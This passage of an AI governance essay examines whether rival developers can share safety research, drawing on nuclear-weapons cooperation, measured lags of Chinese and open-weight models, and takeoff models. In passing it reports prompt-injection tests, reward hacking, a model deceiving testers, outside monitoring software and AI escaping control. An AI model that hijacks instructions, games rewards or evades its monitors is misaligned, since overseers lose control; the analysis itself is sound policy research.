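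Safety measures for drivers can leave people outside the car worse off. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. The rule gave drivers better protection in a crash, but it did not protect the people beside the track. The public could face a similar risk if AI developers used better safety methods to justify releasing more dangerous systems.

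Racing drivers are an extreme case, because going slightly faster can win a race. Ordinary motorists gain little from extra speed, and *notes on risk compensation* acknowledges that many studies in other fields have found that riskier behaviour offsets little or none of the safety gain. Some of those studies may have missed slow changes in behaviour, since people need time to notice that something has become safer. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions* reported that explosions had greatly increased since coal miners began using Davy's safety lamp, and blamed miners who trusted it too much, though more mining could also have caused the increase.

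AI developers resemble racing drivers in that a small advantage can be worth a lot, but nobody appears to have measured risk compensation among developers. The essay's one AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models more reliable and so may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is plausible, but the author offers it as a guess.

The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence against the idea that people simply offset safety gains by taking more risks. A player who always chose the unsafe move faced a 90 percent risk of a setback in one group and a 60 percent risk in another. The two groups chose unsafe moves about equally often, although risk compensation should have made the 60 percent group more reckless. A safety method that cut the risk by a third would therefore have cut setbacks by roughly a third.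 The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its members did seem more reckless, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. The experiment also did not let players respond to lower risk by building something more powerful.

### What limits the offset

One objection to this argument, raised by a reader of *notes on risk compensation*, is that AI companies are not holding back much out of concern for safety and perhaps never will, in which case safety work is simply good. The author largely agreed about the present, but thought that restraint could become more important as systems become more dangerous. This may have begun to happen, since several company heads have now backed slower development. If they do slow down, they will have more room to speed up again when safety improves. Pooling safety research is therefore most reliable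 on its own among reckless developers, while cautious developers have a greater need for an agreed limit on capabilities as well.

Customers can also refuse to buy unsafe products. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. A number called θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance with the same safety spending halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. If θ is zero or negative, higher performance does not make safety harder to achieve. The paper suggests this may happen where only safe products sell, since people are unlikely to buy a driverless car that is not very safe.

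That assumption is reasonable for driverless cars, but Jensen and colleagues give no sales data for it, and they note that a trade-off remains even there. A company can let its cars drive themselves only on highways, or also on city streets, which is more useful and more dangerous. Buyers also care most about accidents that could hurt them. A company could sell a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes while its most powerful system seriously endangered people who are not its customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems as things that can stop competition from reducing safety. Liability and coordination seem more promising for preventing catastrophes, because customers cannot easily judge that risk when they choose a product.

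Making winning less important also weakens the offset. Bova and colleagues extend the original race model with an agreement under which the winner gives away part of its prize. If firms pledge half of it to causes they value as much as their own profits, they halve their effective enmity. When capabilities are public, a leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For a fully hostile leader with a lead of 0.4, the pledge would raise the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

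Developers can also choose safety research that gives them less room to move faster. *notes on risk compensation* recommends work that makes the systems companies are about to release much safer but does less for the more powerful systems they are holding back out of fear. Tests that reveal a danger are also a good choice, because they can correct a developer's belief that a system is safer than it is.

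## What rivals can share without giving away capability

A developer may want its rival's systems to be safer but still refuse to share its safety research, because the research could also make those systems more capable and help the rival catch up. This side effect is called a capability externality. How much it hurts the leader depends on what the rival already knows. If the leader explains a method it has used for a year, it gives up part of its lead, unless the follower read about the method long ago. A method that is new to both sides may not change the lead, but it brings both of them closer to dangerous systems.

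Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so sharing safety research would be easy to justify if it didn't also give away capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some safety advances give little competitive edge, much like the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. But safety methods differ greatly in how much of an edge they give.

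### What a rival would gain besides safety

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains another to give answers that the first scores highly. The procedure works whatever the people prefer. A developer could use it to teach a model either American ideals of freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out. A rival could also gain more than a better product. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on human feedback, acknowledges that better predictions of what people want could make the strongest systems more capable.

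The basic training method has been public for years, so a leader would lose almost nothing by explaining it now. It would lose more by sharing its unpublished improvements, but an agreement to pool training methods would be of little use without them.

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Its main safety purpose is to provide evidence that a system is safe enough to use. RAND notes that in a few cases its discoveries have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made the systems more efficient but no safer. Efficiency would be especially useful to Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. With only a few cases, this side effect is not large, but it is hard to predict which discovery will have it next, so a leader could not simply withhold the risky findings and share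 the rest.

Sharing tests for dangerous capabilities can help a rival develop those capabilities. RAND warns that a developer could use a test of cyberattack skills to help train those skills into a model. Many tests also come with elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now part of some developers' standing instructions to their systems. A leader in AI could share the test questions and withhold its elicitation techniques, but then the rival might underestimate what its own model can do, and the test would protect both of them less.

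Researchers have known for some time that safety research can also improve capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a checklist for recording whether a project improves general abilities such as reasoning or planning. A yes is some evidence, though not decisive, that the project does not favour safety over capability. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes such a checklist, filled in for its own tests. The paper deliberately leaves out every idea for improving capabilities, but concedes that later efforts to build systems that pass the tests might make those systems more capable. It considers this unlikely and adds that the same risk applies to all research on evaluation.

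Verification methods check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A rival using these methods would mostly learn about things other than AI techniques. For example, inspectors in a data centre might see what hardware it contains, how its owner protects it and where it is vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore consider it a central research problem to show whether a developer has complied while revealing as little else as possible.

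### How Bucknall and colleagues compare the options

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways cooperation with a rival could go wrong. It could advance the world's most capable AI systems, which a state would dislike if it wanted those gains for itself. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets, including ones that have little to do with AI. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require that country to describe its infrastructure in detail. Finally, the rival could use the cooperation to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

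They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances the most capable systems | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
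| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or criteria for judging a company's safety plans. They are the safest to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. The remaining danger is largely political, since states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

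Verification is nearly as safe for rivals to work on together, because they can decide in advance exactly what each may check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A rival that helped design a verification system could try to build in a way to cheat. To make that harder, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying people who find flaws.

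Infrastructure means shared tools for safety research, from testing software to a jointly owned cluster of computers. A partner could use such a cluster to develop dangerous systems, although the others would have a better chance of noticing than if it used its own machines. The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. Two governments could compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing much, but not tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Joint testing can also require access to the other side's models.

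These ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' own judgements. They say that verification and protocols look less difficult than infrastructure and evaluations, but not that rivals should avoid the latter two. They do not rate new training methods or interpretability, the kinds of research most likely to make a system itself safer.

Protocols and verification are the best candidates for sharing, but each helps most in particular circumstances. Protocols are safe to share because they contain little new knowledge, so they help most when a developer has been ignoring what is already known. Verification lets one party check what another is doing, which is most useful once they have agreed to limit something. The research that rivals can most easily do together may therefore contribute more to an agreement to limit capabilities than to one to share safety research.

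RAND is even more cautious, and suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical subjects with China altogether. It proposes talking instead about risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that call for greater concern. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations required in some form by early 2025. RAND accepts much of the objection that China's researchers will discover most American techniques anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

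### Know-how that documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a task or by working beside someone who can do it. A recipe can include the kneading time, for example, but a baker learns from practice how the dough should feel when it is ready. Laboratories depend heavily on this kind of knowledge. Published methods seldom record the failed attempts, or how an experienced scientist can tell that an experiment is going wrong.

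*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, focuses on the role of tacit knowledge in cases where the United States helped, or did not help, its nuclear rivals secure their weapons. When a safety device is simple, one side can explain the idea and leave the other to build it. A complex device is harder to share because it has to fit the weapon it protects, and a general description leaves too much out. Scientists from both sides then need to work together, which risks revealing something about each side's weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from Ding's study that complex safety technologies require both robust technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

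Close contact creates the risk of giving away capability, but it also builds the trust that makes this risk tolerable. It can even reduce how much rivals have to disclose, because scientists who know each other's field well can get by on hints where strangers would need a full explanation. Rivals who wait for an emergency to start talking may therefore be able to share only the simplest things.

### Coded locks for warheads

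The early permissive action links that the United States described to the Soviet Union were very simple. The strategist Thomas Schelling said that a twelve-year-old given the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes. RAND adds that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped.

China was less successful in getting help with these locks. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and he brought home a request for such help. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

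Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China still relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also thought that Russia might by then have helped China with the locks. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China, and the United States had missed a chance to build a relationship by refusing.

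Chinese scientists asked again in the early 1990s, reportedly for help with older types of lock, and again received none. American officials did not know how to explain their current locks without saying too much about the weapons around them. Ding attributes part of this difficulty to the lack of earlier contact between the two countries' scientists. The chief scientist of Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, recalled that his Chinese counterparts had confused the locks with a different technique.

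This explains the modern locks well, but it cannot fully explain the older ones, which were easy to describe and revealed little. The legal objection and the fear of looking soft on China seem to have mattered more for those.

The United States also declined to share the locks with Pakistan, partly for a different reason. American policymakers worried that risk compensation would raise the overall danger here too, with Pakistan keeping its weapons at higher readiness once it had better control over their launch.

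### Working with Russian weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on dismantling warheads safely and securing the buildings that held them, under an agreement signed in December 1994. They also helped develop an automated Russian system that tracked the location and condition of warheads. Because the system connected to the warheads themselves, it was one of the most sensitive things the two countries could have discussed.

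The Americans told the Russians when an approach was unlikely to work, without handing over their own designs or saying what they had done instead. The hints were useful because the scientists already knew each other and had worked on many of the same problems.

The United States and Russia also found a way to check a warhead without learning its secrets. Plutonium gives off radiation that can show whether a container holds weapons material, but a full reading also reveals the material's age, mass and exact composition, and Russian law protected some of that information. At Los Alamos in 2000, the two countries demonstrated an "information barrier", a sealed system that took the full reading but showed inspectors only a yes or no to questions such as whether the plutonium was weapons grade.

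The exchange ended in 2005 amid rising costs and worsening relations, and no treaty ever used the information barrier. The collaboration is still good evidence that rivals can work together on a sensitive safety technology, but the circumstances were unusual. Russia was in turmoil, and both governments feared that terrorists might get hold of its weapons. The two countries were also near equals in nuclear weapons expertise. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so neither had much to learn from the other about making bombs.

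### Working with Chinese weapons scientists

China had carried out only 45 or 46 nuclear tests, and American officials were much more wary of it. When American and Chinese laboratories began an exchange in the mid-1990s, Hecker hoped it would cover basic science and eventually the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department limited it to a few subjects, such as export controls, verifying agreements and protecting nuclear materials. An interagency group supervised the scientists' contacts.

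The exchange worked within those limits. In June 1998 the two sides set up a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to guard and track nuclear material. Chinese scientists also held things back, turning down a proposed experiment on detecting nuclear tests because they feared it would help the Americans work out how powerful China's past tests had been.

In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and the exchange between weapons scientists never recovered.

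A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that spies had obtained real secrets, which had probably helped China's weapons research, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also warned against ending scientific contacts. The exchange's workshops cannot have been the source of the stolen secrets, because the evidence of the theft came from an informant who approached the CIA in 1995, and the exchange held its first workshops in 1996. Earlier visits are harder to rule out. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, though he ran the laboratory for much of the period and had championed the exchange.

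Both sides tried to restart their cooperation in the 2000s. The general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. American officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and they never sent the letter.

American cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes resumed. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside the city. The Americans could no longer see directly how much of this work reached China's weapons sites. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, says official engagement has since stalled again. It helped to host a meeting of Chinese and American experts at the centre in July 2026.

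Hecker's account also shows how differently the two sides saw the exchange. In 2004 a former head of China's main weapons laboratory told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related matters. The laboratory really wanted cooperation in basic science, which would improve its own research at lower cost. Hecker believes that China cared less about the details of any American weapon than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked their computer models, knowledge that stays useful after a weapon design goes out of date.

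This makes it harder to keep capability out of an exchange on safety, because officials who forbid a subject still cannot easily stop a visitor from noticing how a good laboratory works. Hecker still thinks the exchange was right, because it made nuclear material safer and gave the Americans a view of China's programme that they have since lost.

### How far AI resembles these cases

An early permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon, was close to ideal to share. It was simple and separate from the rest of the weapon, and it did not make the bomb more powerful. Ding considers proposals for "permissive action links for AI", but most of what makes a model behave well comes from training, which changes the model itself. A developer cannot separate that from the model and give it to a rival.

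The nearest equivalent may be software that monitors a model from outside and stops it when it does something forbidden. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could test such control systems together without the risks of testing each other's models directly. But the software could still make customers more willing to trust a powerful model with important work, and American officials had a similar worry about Pakistan.

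Some AI safety methods are easier to share than any nuclear technology was. A training method may fit into a few pages and a test into a file of code, so a rival can use them without meeting the people who made them. Ding's concern about close contact therefore matters less. But the capability externality spreads just as easily, and the leader can't take a file back once the rival has it. The leader therefore has to judge what the rival could learn from the file itself.

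Other safety work depends on access to models and staff. To find out why an unreleased model deceived its testers, an outside researcher might need to study its internal workings and training, and talk to the people who trained it. Ding's argument applies well here, because the researcher would also learn which ideas the company had tried and dropped. Such hints helped Russian scientists build a safer system, but in an AI laboratory they could save a competitor months of failed experiments. Joint work on a model that both sides already have, such as one that anyone can download, would expose much less.

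AI developers may be able to build something like the information barrier. A tester could run secret questions on a secret model inside a sealed computing environment, and both sides would see only the final score. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that these environments can keep the questions private. This would suit a test for dangerous capabilities, where a yes or no may be enough, but would be of little help to a researcher who needs to understand why a model failed.

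Secrecy is also much looser in AI than it was in the weapons laboratories. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there published deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Much of the know-how that a safety exchange might leak has therefore already spread, though probably not what the leading companies have learned in the past year.

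The political lessons of the exchange with China may apply to AI better than the technical ones. The exchange collapsed over accusations that nobody has tied to its workshops, and Hecker sees an alarming resemblance to the Cox Report in a recent congressional report that accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research. An AI company that invited Chinese researchers to study its models could face similar accusations. A written record of what each side had shared and official approval of the subjects beforehand would help the company respond, but the laboratories had such approval in the 1990s and it did not protect them.

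Trust also takes time to build. The Russian exchange drew on years of earlier contact, while a new generation of AI models can arrive within months. RAND therefore recommends that American experts start meeting their Chinese counterparts before they have anything sensitive to share, even if at first they only discuss rules and repeat what they already agree on.

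## How fast techniques are copied

Rivals eventually copy a leader's techniques even if the leader shares nothing. How quickly they do so affects how much the leader gives up by sharing its techniques and how long it could slow down before a rival caught up.

### How techniques reach a rival

Techniques spread through papers, open-weight models, training on a rival's outputs, staff moves and theft. Papers are the most open of these channels, and they often come with code that anyone can use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vLLM, a free program that lets the same hardware do two to four times as much work when running a language model. It also finds that company researchers in the US and China cite models from both countries.

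Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers its developer set during training. A rival who does so has a working system, though not the data or failed attempts behind it, and can then improve the system. In every size class that Jin and colleagues examined, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the original on standard tests. Chinese developers have built extensively on American open models, and Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek spread quickly among American developers. American patents almost never mention the Chinese models, but Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use them more than they disclose.

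A developer can also ask a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, requires no access to the rival's weights or staff. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese companies owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of those companies deny this. Distillation is getting harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers now obscure their models' step-by-step reasoning, which would be more useful for training a copy than the answers alone.

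Distillation can copy only what appears in the rival model's outputs. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest American models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If American models refuse to demonstrate attacks on software, a model distilled from them gets few examples to learn from. That is plausible, but Moonshot might also have put less work into this area.

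Staff who change employers take their know-how with them. The chief executive of Moonshot and the chief AI scientist of Tencent, both Chinese companies, returned to China from the US. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American labs and have fewer chips for experiments. Job changes therefore probably bring less know-how to China than the famous cases suggest, although one well-placed person could still save a rival months of work.

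A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished system at once, but would not learn how to build the next one. Stolen notes on training methods would be useful for longer. Theft is also the hardest channel to measure, because the victim may never notice it or may choose to keep it secret.

### How far behind the followers are

The newest measurement is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) scores each major open-weight model on an index of general ability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag of open-weight models had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

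Others have used different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index from the research group Epoch AI, which has also used it to compare Chinese and American models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at skills useful for cyberattacks.

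| Who measured | What they compared with the leaders | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | The best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | about 4 months |
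| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |

Some of this variation comes from how people define a lag. Leading models come out weeks or months apart, so a follower's score rarely equals that of any earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three methods, which are counting back to the leading model just above the follower's score, counting back to the one just below it, and comparing smooth lines fitted to both sides' scores. The first, which Raschka uses, tends to make the lag look short, and the second makes it look long. scaling01 prefers the third. The choice can matter a lot. Edwards and Emberson's four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, but 8 points would take about seven months at the leaders' average pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year.

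Test scores also overstate the ability of models trained for those tests. Many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

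A gap in test scores is even harder to interpret than a gap measured in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October 2026 that a DeepSeek model had scored 81.1 on one benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. A month later, Tom's Hardware gave scores of 47 for the leading Chinese model and 65 for the leading American one on a different index. Such figures help explain why people disagree so much about the size of the American lead. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited both David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who thought the US was six to nine months ahead, and a Stanford report suggesting that China had largely erased the American advantage.

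It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a narrower gap in cyber skills than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Edwards and Emberson's estimate rose to four months from three in October 2025. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach as much as nine months, because the US has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies are guarding their models' outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days do not fit that forecast well. All the measured lags also depend on what companies choose to release, since, as Raschka notes, a company may have reached a given score earlier with a private model.

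These figures don't measure how much the followers copied. A developer six months behind might be copying everything, or it might be doing all its own research more slowly. The difference matters if the leader stops, because there would then be nothing new to copy.

### Whether safety techniques spread as fast

The evidence on safety techniques is less direct because these studies measure lags in ability, not safety. CAISI did test GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known ways of hijacking a model through the emails, calendar entries and documents it is handling, and none worked. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions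 more often than the American models did.

Kimi K3 was less cautious, and The Decoder reports that it helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting. Z.ai, however, seems to have become more careful. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company delayed publishing the weights of its next model because of the cyber risk. It also worked to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn a reward without properly doing the task.

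GLM-5.2's mixed results make some commercial sense. Resistance to hijacking helps sell a model, because businesses don't want an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Refusing questions about biology mostly protects other people and may annoy customers. One model is thin evidence, but if others show the same pattern, safety techniques that improve a product spread about as fast as capability techniques, while those that protect only outsiders spread more slowly.

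A company may know how to make its model refuse and decide not to, so differences in behaviour do not by themselves show which companies know a technique. Developers in many recent incidents likewise did not use safety methods that already existed. A company that publishes its model's weights has less reason to train the model to refuse, because users can remove the refusals. CAISI also tested the models under somewhat different conditions. It tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but it ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, which left out any filters on Z.ai's service.

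A model trained on the answers of a rival's model may pick up its refusals along with its skills, without its developer learning how to produce them. Good behaviour can therefore be misleading evidence that safety knowledge has spread. Measuring that spread would require recording when each method first appeared and when each rival developer began to use it.

### A model of a leader and a follower

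Gan's takeoff model shows how copying affects a leader that wants to slow down. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability is 0 at the start of this period and 1 at the end.

Computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. A developer divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Capability then grows like this:

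speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute spent on capability research)

Research productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the research. Speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only about 3 of those months.

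Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. A year of it at the full-speed share adds about 1.03. Spending four times that share makes learning only one and a half times as fast. The hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, depends on that knowledge:

hazard = (danger from models in use + danger from training stronger ones) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research therefore cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The danger from training grows with the speed of progress, so it disappears during a pause. The danger from models already in use continues but falls as knowledge accumulates.

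The follower starts six months behind and makes progress in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower progresses partly through its own research, which speeds up as its compute and capability grow, and partly through diffusion. Each month it copies a fraction δ of what the leader has and it lacks, so it copies less as the gap narrows.

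Gan presents all these inputs as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. Several of them, including the 18 months and the six-month lag, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-month lag, at least, is within the range that people have measured. Gan also tries a variant in which the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress in addition to doing its own safety research, which may be closer to the truth for techniques that improve a product.

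### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Suppose the leader halts. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose also that the follower's own research closes a constant amount of the gap, a, each month. When the gap is G, the follower closes a + δG of it per month. The time it needs to close a starting gap of G₀ is then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u compares copying with own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by that lag gives:

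catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower copies almost nothing, u is close to 0 and the ratio is close to 1, so a follower six months behind needs about six months to catch up. The ratio reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, meaning that copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. That follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. The table shows this second follower month by month, starting from a gap of 100 points.

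| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Points per month from copying | Points per month from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

By month nine, the follower is progressing at less than a third of its original speed because it has already copied most of what the leader had.

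Gan took a catch-up time of 12 months, also from the AI Futures Project's example, and worked backwards from it. In the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, this implies that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The result is sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simple formula implies that copying supplies 94 percent of progress for a follower that is four months behind, and 58 percent for one that is eight months behind. The real catch-up time is unknown, because the leader would have to halt for anyone to measure it.

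For a given lag, a follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner. In the full model, a follower six months behind needs 9.1 months to catch up if copying supplies 61 percent of its initial progress, 7.6 months if it supplies 41 percent, and 6 months if it supplies none. A leader considering a pause should therefore look at how much its rival relies on copying as well as how far behind the rival is.

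Making copying harder gives the leader more time if the follower's own research stays the same. Halving δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The gain is modest because the follower does the last part of the work mostly through its own research. Slowing that research by a quarter, Gan's stand-in for tighter chip controls, gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months. Gan does not estimate how feasible either measure is or what it would cost.

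A leader could also slow down without stopping. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research moves at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Because research speed scales with the square root of research compute, the leader can match that pace with less than 2 percent of its usual research compute, or about 0.86 percent of all its compute. It would then stay ahead, although its lead could become very small.

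Copying may not fade as smoothly as the model assumes. A follower that stole the leader's best AI system could close the whole gap in a day. The leader in the model is a country's most capable AI programme, not one company, so if one American company halted while another carried on, a Chinese follower would still have something new to copy.

### If every company published at once

In that model only the follower copies. Gan's companion paper on competing companies considers the opposite extreme, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately and all of them work from one shared frontier. In that case, the companies slow to the pace they would choose if they set one common rule.

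Delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period, which is the sum of the monthly hazards, so 12 months at 1 percent make 12 percent. A company racing against two others accepts another month of delay only if it lowers this total by about 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 comes from the company counting only a third of the danger its speed adds, and 7.5 comes from the better chance of winning the commercial prize by arriving early.

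Immediate publication removes the 7.5 points because no company can get ahead. It also removes the 0.5, because when three companies share a frontier, extra research by one of them adds as much danger as before but brings that company's success forward by only a third as much. The company therefore faces three times as much danger as before for each month it saves, the same amount per month as the industry as a whole.

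Impatience is the companies' only remaining reason to hurry. On average, they cut capability research from 50 percent of their compute to 0.06 percent, and the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to 69. If arriving early stopped affecting who won the prize but each company kept its findings private, they would still spend 0.33 percent of their compute on capability research, and the takeoff period would last 55 months.

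Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of this ideal. A company that delays publication keeps a head start for the length of the delay. By Gan's formula, a company three months ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins the prize about 39 percent of the time, instead of a third, so part of the incentive to hurry returns. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed that research up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the paper leaves out. Companies that wanted to share findings only with each other would need a way to keep them from everyone else.

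Today's open-weight models are even further from the ideal because they trail those of the leading companies, which keep their newest findings private. Publishing a model also gives people outside the industry access to its abilities. The catastrophe in Gan's model is AI escaping human control, so the model does not account for misuse by outsiders. Yet Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks.

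A pooling agreement would not slow the race in the same way. Companies that shared only their safety research could still get ahead of each other in capability, so they would have almost as much reason to hurry as before.

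## When rivals can hold to a limit on capabilities

Two developers that would both gain from slowing down may not need a treaty. If each can see what the other is doing, each has a reason to hold back, because speeding up would probably lead the other to do the same. This restraint is fragile, though, and countries that distrust each other will also want inspections.

### Restraint without a treaty

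Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate g that is less than 1. When either firm goes above the threshold, both face the same hazard.

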